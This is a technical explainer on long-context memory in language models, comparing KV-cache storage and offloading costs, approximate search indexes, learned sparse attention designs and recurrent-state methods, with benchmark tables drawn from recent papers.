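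Infini-attention succeeded on a million-token test in which the filler was a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. A million tokens of this filler contain very little to remember, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a million tokens of a real document.

The growing memory didn't match full attention on everything. On the whole RULER benchmark at 4,000 tokens, it averaged 38.6, compared with 47.2 for full attention and 33.2 for the fixed memory. But its attention computation was 7.9 times as fast as full attention's during decoding at 32,768 tokens, and 1.8 times as fast during prefill.

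### Which information survives

How well a detail survives depends largely on how predictable it is. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tested Gated DeltaNet, another model with a matrix memory of fixed size, on texts of about a thousand tokens. Gated DeltaNet recalled 99.6% of hidden words, 38.4% of numbers and 0.4% of long random identifiers. Softmax attention recalled at least 93% of each type.

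Identifying one word among perhaps 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information, so a compressed state can retain little about a word and still be enough to recover it. An identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits contains up to 128 bits, and no digit helps the model predict the next. This difference also explains how gist tokens can be poor at exact recall while the Compressive Transformer does well on rare words. Every word in WikiText-103 is a single token, so recalling a name takes one correct prediction instead of a long series.

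A text's topic, its recurring names and facts that fit their surroundings survive a good deal of compression. A detail that appears once, has little to do with the rest of the text and must be recalled exactly is the most likely to be lost. Contracts, program code and tables of figures contain many such details, so a model working with them needs the original states or text.

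## What does a cached memory cost to store and search?

Keeping the original states preserves exact details, but the states take up far more space than the text they came from. Each layer stores one key and one value per key-value head for every token:

$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. With 16-bit numbers, the cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or 16.8 GB for 128,000 tokens and 131 GB for a million. The text itself takes about four bytes per token, or about 4 MB for a million tokens.

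A much smaller model can have almost as large a cache. Qwen3-0.6B has less than a tenth of the parameters, but each of its 28 layers has the same number and size of key-value heads, so its cache takes 115 kB per token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) compares the model's cache for a collection of documents with an ordinary search index, which stores one vector per document. The index takes about 20 MB, roughly a thousandth of the space.

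In the small research models with 12 layers and eight heads of 128 components, one token requires 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers in each layer that stores it.

| Memory | Calculation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 2,048 tokens in every layer | 2,048 × 2,048 × 12 | 50 million |
| Memorizing Transformer, 65,000 tokens in one layer, plus the same cache | 2,048 × 65,000 + 50 million | 183 million |
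| Infini-attention, one matrix and one vector per head | 128 × 129 × 8 × 12 | 1.6 million |

These totals match those of Munkhdalai and colleagues. Giving all twelve layers a 65,000-token memory would take 1.6 billion numbers. Training multiplies the storage again, because each document in the batch needs its own memory. With 512-token segments, Wu and colleagues trained on 256 documents at once, so their 65,000-token memories held 34 billion numbers in total, spread over 32 TPU cores.

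### Ways to store less

Each factor in the formula is something a designer can reduce. For Llama-3.1-8B, a million tokens would take:

| What the model stores | GB |
|---|---|
| Keys and values as designed | 131 |
| The same with a separate key and value for each of its 32 query heads | 524 |
| Keys and values in 8 of the 32 layers | 33 |
| Keys and values in one layer | 4 |
| Keys and values in all layers, at 8 bits per number | 66 |
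| Hidden states in all layers, instead of keys and values | 262 |

Llama saves three quarters of the space by having four query heads share each key and value. Multi-head latent attention saves more by storing one short vector per token in each layer, from which every head derives its keys and values. In *FlashOffloading*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the cache size for GLM-5.2, which stores 576 numbers per token in each of 78 layers and 128 more in each of 21 layers for searching. At 16 bits per number, that is 95 kB per token. The model has more than twice as many layers as Llama-3.1-8B but a smaller cache per token.

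*KVSeal* (2026) compresses the cache without loss, whereas storing fewer bits usually means rounding the numbers. It encodes a page of 16 tokens in about 0.02 ms.

Storing hidden states instead of keys and values saves space in some models but not others. In the small research models, a hidden state has 1,024 numbers, half as many as a token's keys and values in one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096, twice as many as the keys and values, because the model has few key-value heads. The model also has to recompute keys and values from hidden states whenever it reads them. *Memory as a cache* (2026) tried this kind of recomputation in a model that attends to stored memory vectors. Peak memory use fell, but throughput dropped to between a tenth and a fifth of what it was without recomputation.

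### Writing, searching, moving and attending

A memory takes up space, and the system also needs time to write it, search it, move the results to the processor and attend to them.

Writing to the memory usually takes little extra computation, because the model computes the keys and values anyway. The extra work is copying them and building an index. *RetroInfer* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) copied the cache to the computer's main memory and grouped similar keys into clusters. Copying added 0.4% to prefill time, and the whole system added 6% at 120,000 tokens and 3% at a million. The percentage falls because the system clusters each stretch of 8,000 tokens separately, so the clustering work grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the attention work grows faster.

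Indexing time matters more when a model reads a lot and writes little. *TesseraKV* (Wong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an index on agent tasks that averaged 12 turns, each with about 10,000 new input tokens and 279 output tokens. Over a whole task, the model spent 5.4 seconds reading input, including 1.9 seconds building and updating the index.

Moving a cache from host memory to the GPU takes a long time because the link between them is slow. On common GPUs, GPU memory is about 60 times as fast as this link, according to Chen and colleagues. Their server's link carries 32 GB per second, so moving Llama's 16.8 GB cache for 128,000 tokens would take about half a second for every new token. To finish the transfer while other work is running, a system has to leave more than 98% of the cache in host memory.

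RetroInfer retrieves 1.8%, or 0.3 GB and 9 ms by the same arithmetic. Successive tokens tend to use many of the same keys, so it also keeps recently used ones on the GPU. With space for 5% of the cache, the GPU already held 79% to 94% of the keys needed, so these did not have to be fetched over the link.

Wong and colleagues' measurements separate the cost of moving from the rest. They ran Command-R-7B on a B200 GPU with 64 requests of 16,000 tokens each and retrieved either 128 or 512 keys per head:

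| Keys retrieved | RULER score | Cache on the GPU (ms per step) | Cache in host memory (ms per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 80.0 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| 512 | 86.5 | 12.2 | 17.9 |

Retrieving four times as many keys took 1% longer when the cache was on the GPU and 38% longer when it was in host memory. The larger selection also fit less well in the GPU's store of recently used keys.

Attending to the retrieved tokens takes little time, so in long contexts the search takes longer than the attention. When TesseraKV retrieved 512 keys per head, the search took 33% of the combined search and attention time at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 128,000. Attending to the retrieved keys was 14 to 33 times as fast as full attention, or 9 to 12 times as fast with the search included.

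### Exact, approximate and block-level search

An exact search compares the query with every stored key. Full attention does the same and also reads every value, so an exact search reads at least half as much data as the attention it replaces.

Wu and colleagues used a simple approximate search that found about 90% of the true best matches. On TPUv3 processors, a training step for a model of about 200 million parameters took 0.2 seconds without a memory, 0.25 seconds with a memory of 8,000 tokens and 0.6 seconds with 65,000. The added time grew eightfold, as did the memory, so this approximation did not avoid the linear growth. The smaller memory brought most of the improvement in perplexity. Approximations that used less computation and missed more matches did not noticeably harm the model.

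Standard nearest-neighbour indexes avoid most comparisons in one of two ways. An inverted file (IVF) groups similar keys into clusters, compares the query with each cluster's centre, and searches only the closest clusters. A graph index such as HNSW links each key to similar keys, and the search follows these links as long as the match improves.

Block-level search, as in Landmark Attention and InfLLM, compares the query only with representatives of blocks of tokens. If each 64-token block has one representative, searching 128,000 tokens takes 2,000 comparisons per head. The tokens in a retrieved block are also stored side by side, so they are faster to move.

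Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *RetrievalAttention*, using a Llama-3-8B adapted to long contexts. The accuracy figures below are for looking up one entry in a long list of keys and values. The times are in seconds per new token for a single request with 128,000 tokens. All the searches run on the CPU except InfLLM's.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 keys | Accuracy, 2,000 keys | RTX 4090, 24 GB | A100, 80 GB |
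|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, cache on the GPU | 17.5 (all keys) | | Out of memory | 0.033 |
| InfLLM (blocks) | – | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Exact search | 8.5 | 14.5 | 0.922 | 0.564 |
| IVF | 9.5 | 14.0 | 0.373 | 0.345 |
| RetrievalAttention | 9.0 | 14.0 | 0.188 | 0.155 |

InfLLM was fast but almost always missed the entry. The other searches were about equally accurate and differed mainly in speed. Even an exact search lost half the accuracy when it returned only 100 keys, so some of the loss comes from retrieving too few keys, not from a poor index.

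### Why ordinary indexes work badly for attention

Standard indexes are designed for queries that resemble the vectors they should retrieve. Queries in a typical document search do, because one model turns both questions and documents into vectors. In attention, queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so the two sets of vectors can lie in quite different regions. Liu and colleagues found queries more than ten times as far from the keys as the keys were from each other, using a distance measure that accounts for the spread of the keys.

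Suppose an index holds three keys, A = (1, 4), B = (1, −4) and C = (0, 4). An ordinary index would group A with C, because they are close together, and put B elsewhere. Suppose also that queries vary only in their first component, with the second fixed at 0. The query (10, 0) scores 10 on A, 10 on B and 0 on C, so the search should return A and B. The index has separated these two keys because they differ in their second component, which has no effect on the scores.

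Liu and colleagues measured the effect on real models. To find at least 95% of the 100 best keys, IVF had to scan 30% to 50% of all keys. HNSW got stuck on keys that matched better than their neighbours but were not the best overall. When they used keys as queries, scanning 1% to 5% was enough, so the indexes themselves worked.

RetrievalAttention builds its graph from the queries the model computes during prefill. For each of these queries, the GPU finds the exact nearest keys, and the system links keys found for the same query. In the example, it would link A and B. It then discards the queries. Each later query scans only 1% to 3% of the keys. Every query head requires a separate index, because even heads that share keys have differently distributed queries. For Llama-3-8B, that means 1,024 indexes, although they can share one copy of the keys and values.

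*CTkvr* (2025) groups earlier queries into clusters. It compares a new query with the cluster centres on the GPU, collects the keys associated with the closest clusters, and ranks those keys on the CPU.

TesseraKV applies the same idea to blocks, grouping keys whose scores rise and fall together as the query changes, even if they are far apart in the text. It uses the document and the user's question to estimate how the queries vary, stretches the key vectors accordingly, and clusters the stretched vectors. The derivation assumes a layer without position encoding, like the global layers of several recent models.

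Wong and colleagues also correct the score of each group. Suppose a group contains two keys that score 4 and 0. Their average key scores 2, and $e^2$ is 7.4. But softmax uses the exponentials of the individual scores, which average $(e^4+e^0)/2=27.8$. The average key therefore understates how much attention a varied group would receive, so TesseraKV adds a bonus that grows with the group's spread. With 128 retrieved keys, the average scores on RULER at 16,000 tokens were:

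| Keys in a group | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the text | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| Similar vectors | 80.9 | 87.4 |
| Scores that vary together | 84.8 | 90.5 |

Full attention scored 95.1. Most of the gain came from no longer using consecutive blocks, and using the queries added a few points. The best setting for the bonus differed between planted facts and ordinary prose, so a general-purpose system would need a compromise setting.

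RetroInfer also uses the average key for clusters it does not retrieve. It stores the number of tokens in each cluster and the sum of their values, so it can estimate the cluster's contribution without moving the cluster's data. This estimate raised accuracy by up to 20% in the paper's tests. At 128,000 tokens, RetroInfer scored within two percentage points of full attention on RULER for all four models.

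### Keeping the cache in host memory or on disk

A search needs only keys or summaries of keys, so a system can keep those on the GPU and the rest elsewhere. *MSA* (2026) does this for 100 million tokens on two A800 GPUs. The model averages each block of 64 tokens, which reduces the estimated cache to 169 GB. The GPUs hold 56 GB of vectors for searching, and host memory holds the compressed keys and values.

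RetrievalAttention avoids most transfers by computing attention where the keys are. The CPU handles the retrieved keys, while the GPU handles the first tokens of the text and a local window. Each returns an output $o$ and the sum $Z$ of its exponentials, and the system combines them:

$$o=\frac{Z_{\text{CPU}}\,o_{\text{CPU}}+Z_{\text{GPU}}\,o_{\text{GPU}}}{Z_{\text{CPU}}+Z_{\text{GPU}}}$$

The result is the same as one softmax over both sets of tokens. Only queries and outputs cross the link between the GPU and the CPU, but the CPU computes far more slowly.

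Most newer systems move the selected tokens to the GPU instead. In FlashOffloading, host memory holds the complete cache during both prefill and decoding. Prefill uses the layers in a fixed order, so the system can load a later layer's cache while the current layer is running. During decoding, the system can't load the selected tokens until the search has finished, so it starts computing attention with the tokens already on the GPU while the missing ones arrive. GLM-5.2 is designed to select 2,048 tokens per query, so moving the cache doesn't change its outputs.

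*Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) keeps exact keys and values in host memory, but decodes faster when it also uses a GPU-side store. On an H200 with a million tokens of context, decoding took 8.35 ms per token when spare GPU memory held the latest part of the input, and 19.8 ms when it did not.

Disks hold more but are even slower. *Unified KV Pooling to Accelerate Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) explains that data moving to or from a disk passes through host memory and the file system. *SIFT* (2026) measured an effective read speed of 3.8 GB per second for document caches scattered across a solid-state disk. At that speed, Llama's million-token cache would take 34 seconds to load, which may be acceptable once at the start of a conversation but not for every token.

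Even a single load can take longer than computing the cache again. Ibrahim (2026), in *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*, served GLM-5.3 on eight B300 GPUs and kept old caches in a store on another machine. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, loading from that store took 0.88 seconds and recomputing took 0.31. Loading from host memory took 0.29, so it barely saved any time. Loading is faster only if

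$$\frac{n}{R}>T_0+\frac{n\,s}{B}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $R$ the number the GPUs can process per second, $s$ the bytes per token, $B$ the bandwidth of the store and $T_0$ a fixed delay. With 52,200 tokens per second and 48.4 kB per token, the store has to deliver at least 2.53 GB per second. It delivered 1.71. The fixed delay of 0.33 seconds also means that prompts shorter than about 17,000 tokens load more slowly than they recompute at any bandwidth.

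Ibrahim then divided the store into eight parts that worked in parallel, which raised the bandwidth to 10.76 GB per second. Under heavy traffic, 99% of requests then finished prefill within 0.67 seconds, down from 83 seconds. Loading a single short prompt was still no faster than recomputing it on the GPUs, but it left the GPUs free for other requests.

### When search costs more than it saves

On the A100, RetrievalAttention took almost five times as long per token as full attention with the whole cache on the GPU. But full attention ran out of memory somewhere between 200,000 and 500,000 tokens, while RetrievalAttention took 0.172 seconds per token even at a million. The RTX 4090 could not hold the whole cache at 128,000 tokens, and recomputing everything for each new token took 44 seconds.

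A server with many users reaches the limit sooner, because each request needs its own cache. An A100 has room for four requests of 128,000 tokens with Llama-3-8B. Moving the caches to host memory lets more requests run together, which can raise the total output even if each user waits longer. These are the published decoding speeds, relative to full attention or, for GLM-5.2, to the same model with its cache on the processor:

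| Measurement | Hardware | Context | Batch size | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, RetrievalAttention | A100 | 128,000 | 1 | 0.21× |
| Chen and colleagues, RetroInfer | A100 | 120,000 | Largest for each system | 4.4× |
| Wong and colleagues, TesseraKV | B200 | 32,000–256,000 | Largest that both can run | 1.23–1.33× |
| Wang and colleagues, FlashOffloading | 32 Ascend 910C cards | 128,000 | 6 per processor, baseline 2 | 1.91× |

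RetroInfer's advantage depends on the larger batches, since full attention was about as fast or slightly faster at small batch sizes. TesseraKV kept the whole cache on the GPU in this test and ran the same batch size as its baseline, so its gain came only from reading fewer keys and values. That gain is small compared with the ninefold or greater speedup of the attention step, because the rest of the model takes as long as before.

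FlashOffloading slows generation for individual users. At 128,000 tokens, the average time per output token rose from 16.6 to 26.0 ms, while total output nearly doubled. At 64,000 tokens, with four requests per processor either way, each decoding step took 24% longer than without offloading. The clearest benefit is at 512,000 and a million tokens, where the baseline could not run even one request.

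Searching a cache saves little time when the text is short. *SeKV* (2026), which keeps a tenth of the cache on an A100 and reconstructs other parts when needed, was 9% to 13% slower than using the full cache for single requests of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Oskin's word index also slowed Llama-3.1-8B slightly at 32,000 tokens, but sped it up at 128,000.

The crossover depends on the search method as well as the length. *PIVOT* (2026) adds a rough first search to the trained index of DeepSeek-V3.2, so that the model scores fewer tokens in detail. During prefill on an H20 GPU, the two-stage search ran at 0.93 times the speed of the original index at 16,000 tokens and 3.87 times at 256,000. For Qwen3-0.6B, selecting documents before attending to them only added overhead with 500 documents, but made decoding 5.4 times as fast with 10,000.

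## How do sparse attention and recurrent models compare with a cached memory?

Sparse attention and recurrent models also handle long text more efficiently than full attention, but neither adds a separate memory. Sparse attention usually keeps the ordinary KV cache, but each token attends to only part of it. A recurrent model replaces the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that it updates with every token.

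### From fixed patterns to learned selection

In the earliest sparse designs, a fixed pattern determines which tokens each token can read. The simplest pattern is a sliding window. Longformer adds a few global tokens that exchange information with the whole text, and StreamingLLM adds attention sinks. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) group these designs together in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* because their patterns do not depend on the text's content. These designs need no search, but a query cannot directly read a sentence that falls outside the pattern, such as "Marie hid the letter in Lyon", however relevant it is.

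With learned selection, the choice depends on the query. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, built one such design, NSA, at DeepSeek and two universities. Each layer processes a query as follows:

1. A small learned network turns each stretch of 32 tokens into one compressed key and one compressed value. A new stretch starts every 16 tokens, so the stretches overlap.
2. The query attends to all the compressed pairs. The result is the first of three outputs, and the attention weights indicate which parts of the text match the query.
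3. The layer adds up these weights for each block of 64 tokens and selects 16 blocks: the first block of the text, the two most recent, and the 13 others with the highest totals. The query attends to the original keys and values in these blocks.
4. The query also attends to the latest 512 tokens.
5. A gate computed from the current token sets how much each of the three outputs contributes.

At 65,536 tokens, a query reads about 4,100 compressed pairs, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, or roughly 5,600 pairs instead of 65,536. The number of compressed pairs still grows with the text, reaching 62,500 at a million tokens.

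Each block is either selected or not, so no gradient passes through the selection. NSA takes its block scores from attention weights that also contribute to the output, so the next-token loss still trains the compressed keys. However, the loss never directly compares a selected block with a rejected one.

MoBA, another learned design from 2025, uses very large blocks, scores each by the average of its keys, and is trained with only the next-token loss, according to Lai and colleagues. The average can understate how well a block with varied keys matches a query, a problem TesseraKV's bonus was meant to correct.

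DeepSeek's own sparse attention scores entries with a separate small component called the lightning indexer. In the version that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the score of stored entry $s$ for token $t$ is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,h}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

The indexer has its own queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$, and the weights $w_{t,h}$ depend on the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two indexer heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and dot products of 2 and −5, the score is 1.4. Without ReLU it would be −0.1, because the bad match in the second head would cancel the good match in the first. All attention heads then read the same top-scoring entries.

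MiniMax Sparse Attention selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens, always including the current block. It scores each block by its best-matching token, so one relevant token is enough to retrieve the block. Every 16 query heads share one selection. Lai and colleagues train the index to match the main heads' attention weights, using a loss that measures the difference between the two distributions. This loss updates only the index. The model uses full attention for the first 40 billion tokens of training while the index learns.

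Yuan and colleagues had tried a similar imitation loss on a 3-billion-parameter model and got a higher training loss than with NSA. Lai and colleagues' 109-billion-parameter model had nearly the same training loss as full attention. The initial period of full attention, the rule that the imitation loss can't affect the rest of the model, or both may explain the difference, but neither paper tests the other's method under the same conditions.

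### How top-k selection differs from kNN attention

Selecting the best tokens from a full KV cache is close to what a Memorizing Transformer does. In both cases a query searches a large set of stored keys, and softmax divides the attention among the few that match best. The Memorizing Transformer searches with its ordinary attention vectors, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's designs search with separate vectors that take less compute.

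The Memorizing Transformer can search its memory in only one layer, and the other layers attend to a local window. Sparse attention usually reaches distant text from many more layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select the top 512 entries and 20 others attend to the whole text in heavily compressed form, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). When several layers can retrieve, a fact retrieved in a low layer can shape the query that a higher layer uses to retrieve another.

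Sparse-attention models also differ from the Memorizing Transformer in training. A sparse-attention model computes every key in the training text with its current weights, so no key is stale and gradients reach the keys it selects. The Memorizing Transformer stores keys from earlier training steps as constants, so gradients don't reach them. But its memory can cover text from far outside the current training segment, while sparse attention is limited to the context window.

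Sparse attention doesn't necessarily save space. MiniMax's design keeps every key and value in every layer, because a later query may need a token that earlier queries didn't. NSA takes slightly more space than full attention because it also stores the compressed pairs. If only one of twelve layers has a cached memory, the distant text takes about a twelfth as much space.

DeepSeek-V4 does save space, by compressing the cache before searching it. One type of layer merges every few tokens into one entry and reads only the entries it selects. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both also read a short window of uncompressed tokens. Outside that window, no layer has the original keys and values, so the design is closer to a searchable compressed memory than to kNN attention.

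DeepSeek-V4 also lets a head give little weight to the whole cache when nothing in it is relevant. Each head has a learned number $z'$, and the softmax adds $e^{z'}$ to its denominator, so the attention weights can sum to much less than one. A Memorizing Transformer can't reduce the memory's contribution in this way for individual tokens, because its gate is the same for every token.

### Recurrent states

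The Recurrent Memory Transformer, from 2022, adds a few memory vectors to each segment. The model processes them together with the text and passes the updated vectors to the next segment. The Block-Recurrent Transformer, from the same year, carries a larger set of state vectors through one layer. The tokens of each block and the state vectors attend to each other, and gates like those of an LSTM control how much of the old state to keep. Both designs use ordinary attention within a segment and must fit everything older into a fixed number of vectors.

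Linear attention updates its state after every token instead. Infini-attention's matrix is one example, and newer designs add ways to forget. Writing vectors as columns, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives the updates of two common ones:

$$\text{GLA:}\quad S_t=S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)+v_tk_t^\top$$
$$\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\big(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t\big)k_t^\top$$

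A query $q_t$ reads the state by multiplication, $o_t=S_tq_t$. In GLA (gated linear attention), the decay $\alpha_t$ shrinks the existing state before the layer adds the new pair. Gated DeltaNet also applies the delta rule, as does the second version of Infini-attention. State-space layers such as Mamba2 developed from the mathematics of dynamical systems, but they also update a fixed-size state with an input-dependent decay.

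A stored pair lasts for long only if the decay factor is extremely close to one. At 0.99 per token, less than 1% of the pair remains after 500 tokens. At 0.999, 14% remains after 2,000. The model therefore has to learn to leave its state almost unchanged while it reads irrelevant text.

Titans replaces the matrix with a small neural network $M$ that keeps learning while the model reads. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, describe its update, which in a consistent sign convention is

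$$G_t=\beta_tG_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2,\qquad M_t=\alpha_tM_{t-1}+G_t$$

For each token, Titans measures how far the network's output for the key is from the token's value, and changes the network's weights to reduce the error. $G_t$ accumulates recent changes, so an unexpected token also affects the updates after it. If $M$ is a matrix, the gradient is $2(Mk-v)k^\top$, and one step adds $2\eta(v-Mk)k^\top$, which is the delta rule again. A network with several layers can store more complicated relations between keys and values, but it also has a fixed size.

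### Memory Caching: checkpoints of a recurrent state

A recurrent state loses old details as it takes in new ones. Memory Caching saves copies of the state before that happens. Behrouz and colleagues divide the text into segments, save the state at the end of each, and let later tokens read all the saved states along with the current one:

$$y_t=\gamma_t^{(s)}M_t^{(s)}(q_t)+\sum_{i<s}\gamma_t^{(i)}M^{(i)}(q_t)$$

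Here $M^{(i)}$ is the checkpoint from segment $i$, and $s$ is the current segment. The weight $\gamma_t^{(i)}$ depends on how well the current token matches the average of segment $i$. If the state is a matrix, the weights are essential, because without them the model could add all the checkpoints into one matrix in advance and would again have a state of fixed size.

A second version reads only the best-matching checkpoints, much as Landmark Attention retrieves blocks, but it retrieves compressed states rather than the original keys and values.

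The method is an ordinary recurrent model when the whole text is one segment, and a form of attention when each token is its own segment. In between, shorter segments need more storage. A matrix state in a head with 128-component keys and values has 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Segments of 256 tokens, the default in the paper's language-modelling tests, would therefore need a quarter of the space of a KV cache, while segments of 16 tokens, the shortest that Behrouz and colleagues used, would need four times the space of the cache.

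Behrouz and colleagues trained and tested models on texts of 16,000 tokens. DLA (deep linear attention) uses linear attention's update, with a small neural network as its state. The last column averages retrieval tests at several lengths.

| Model | Passkey | Number | Long identifier | Retrieval from documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 79.8 | 94.2 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| DLA | 44.0 | 28.2 | 4.0 | 30.5 |
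| DLA, all checkpoints | 82.4 | 54.8 | 18.2 | 38.0 |
| Titans | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 | 31.8 |
| Titans, best checkpoints | 100 | 79.6 | 27.0 | 36.3 |
| Titans, all checkpoints | 100 | 88.2 | 32.2 | 40.5 |

Checkpoints closed most of the gap on documents but not on long identifiers, which are the hardest details to recover from a compressed state. The transformer seems to be a weak baseline, since it missed a fifth of the passkeys at a length it was trained on.

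When the checkpoints' weights no longer depended on what a segment contained, the average score on documents fell from 40.5 to 33.0, barely above plain Titans. On LongBench, using all checkpoints raised Titans' average over the 14 tasks only from 19.5 to 19.8. Its score on trivia questions rose from 26.2 to 49.7, but its score on classifying questions fell from 37.1 to 14.8.

### How many unrelated pairs can a fixed state hold?

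A simple counting argument limits every recurrent model. Suppose a text lists $n$ names, each with a random value, and the model later has to give the value for any name from its state alone. If each value is one of $V$ possibilities, the same names can appear in $V^n$ different lists. Any two of these lists require a different answer to at least one question, so they must leave the model in different states. A state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ forms, and therefore

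$$2^B\ge V^n\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\le\frac{B}{\log_2V}$$

A 128 by 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 262,144 bits. If each value is one of 65,536 tokens, specifying it takes 16 bits, so the matrix can store at most 16,384 key-value pairs by any method. Real models store far fewer because overlapping keys interfere with each other. A KV cache doesn't have this fixed limit because it grows with every token.

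The argument applies only when the pairs are unrelated and any of them might be needed. If the values follow a pattern, the model can store the pattern instead, and a model given the question in advance can ignore the rest of the list. The argument also doesn't rule out solving the problem with a larger state, a second reading of the text, or a few attention layers alongside the recurrent ones.

In *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) tested whether knowing the question in advance improves recall. They trained a small recurrent model, a four-layer RWKV-7 whose state has 16,384 numbers, to recall random pairs. From a list of 1,024 pairs, it recalled 7.5%. When a cue before the list named the key that the question would ask about, it recalled 95%. A transformer recalled everything at this length, with or without the cue. The recurrent model's state had 16 numbers per pair, far more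 than a single token requires, so the counting limit does not explain its low recall without the cue.

Recurrent models trained on ordinary text made much less use of such cues about what to remember. Among the pretrained models that Park and Yang tested on lists of short biographies, only RWKV-7 reliably benefited, and it mostly matched words instead of following the instruction. Telling its largest version to remember a person raised recall of that person's details by 46 percentage points, but telling it to ignore the person also raised recall, by 35 points.

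A recurrent model's limited memory can also be useful. Park and Yang gave models some of the pixels of a handwritten digit and trained them only to repeat those pixels. RWKV-7 learned to fill in the missing pixels with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, while a transformer stayed at chance, 0.50. The transformer could solve the training task by copying, without learning what digits look like. Park and Yang trained only one model of each kind for this comparison.

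### How costs grow with the text

In this table, $N$ is the length of the text, $w$ the local window, $k$ the number of tokens read after a search, and $C$ the segment length in Memory Caching. The entries show how attention or state computation grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Prefill | Decoding, per token | Storage | Exact recall of distant details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | $N^2$ | $N$ | $N$ in every layer | Any token in the context window |
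| Sliding window | $Nw$ | $w$ | $w$ in every layer | Unreliable outside the window |
| Learned selection | $Nk$, plus a cheaper $N^2$ search | $k$, plus a search over $N$ | $N$ in every layer | Any token the search finds |
| kNN memory in one layer | $Nw$, plus an $N^2$ search in one layer | $w$, plus a search over $N$ in one layer | $N$ in one layer, $w$ in the others | Any token the search finds |
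| Recurrent state | $N$ | Constant | Constant | Limited by the size of the state |
| Memory Caching, all checkpoints | $N^2/C$ | $N/C$ | $N/C$ | Limited by the size of each checkpoint |

An approximate index can reduce the computation needed to search a memory, but it may miss matches. Compression before the search, as in NSA and DeepSeek-V4, divides the $N^2$ term by the compression ratio but doesn't remove it.

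Lai and colleagues' formulas show how much the remaining search matters. Their model has 64 query heads with 128 components each, and four index heads. If the index vectors also have 128 components, which reproduces the saving they report, attention over a whole text requires

$$16{,}384\,N^2\ \text{operations in full,}\qquad 512\,N^2+67\text{ million}\times N\ \text{with selection}$$

At about a million tokens, selection reduces the computation by a factor of 28.4, and the search accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining computation. On longer texts, the reduction approaches a limit of a factor of 32.

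A recurrent model's state stays the same size as the context grows, so its memory saving over a KV cache has no ceiling. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter recurrent models have a state of 33.6 million numbers, or 67 MB at 16 bits each. Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache reaches that size after 512 tokens.

### Sparse and full attention with the same training

Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one with NSA and one with full attention, each with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. They trained both on 270 billion tokens of 8,000-token texts and then on longer texts. The NSA model had a lower training loss and higher average scores on nine general benchmarks (45.6 compared with 44.3) and on LongBench (46.9 compared with 43.7).

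Yuan and colleagues also applied retrieval to the full-attention model after training, with a budget of 2,560 tokens per query. InfLLM's block search scored 38.3 on LongBench. An exact search for the best tokens scored 42.3, 1.4 points below full attention, so most of InfLLM's shortfall came from choosing the wrong blocks. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to testing sparse attention against a cached memory, and it favours training the model with its selection method from the start.

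Other groups compared full attention with sliding windows in most layers. *HySparse* (2026) tests a design in which sparse layers reuse the token selection and cache of a nearby full-attention layer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports on window-based versions of a 230-billion-parameter model, which MiniMax obtained by continuing to train a model with full attention. The table shows scores on long texts:

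| Comparison | Test | Full attention | Learned selection | Mostly sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 27B | LongBench | 43.7 | 46.9 | – |
| Lai and colleagues, 109B | RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | – |
| Lai and colleagues, converted model | RULER, 128,000 tokens | 72.0 | 72.1 | – |
| Lai and colleagues, converted model | HELMET, 128,000 tokens | 46.5 | 45.9 | – |
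| *HySparse*, 80B | RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.6 | 90.6 | 72.7 |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Several needles, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | – | 93.0 |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | – | 72.0 |

Learned selection stays within about three points of full attention and sometimes does better. Window-based attention loses much more, although the loss depends on how many full-attention layers remain. *HySparse2* (2026) keeps nine such layers in its window-based baseline because accuracy dropped significantly with fewer. Short tests don't reveal this loss. MiniMax's window-based model matched full attention on general knowledge (85.6 compared with 85.5) and on both RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens.

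Lai and colleagues trained a model with full attention on 2.6 trillion tokens, then switched it to sparse attention for the last 400 billion. The converted model did about as well as a full-attention model on most tests, so a developer doesn't have to train a sparse model from scratch.

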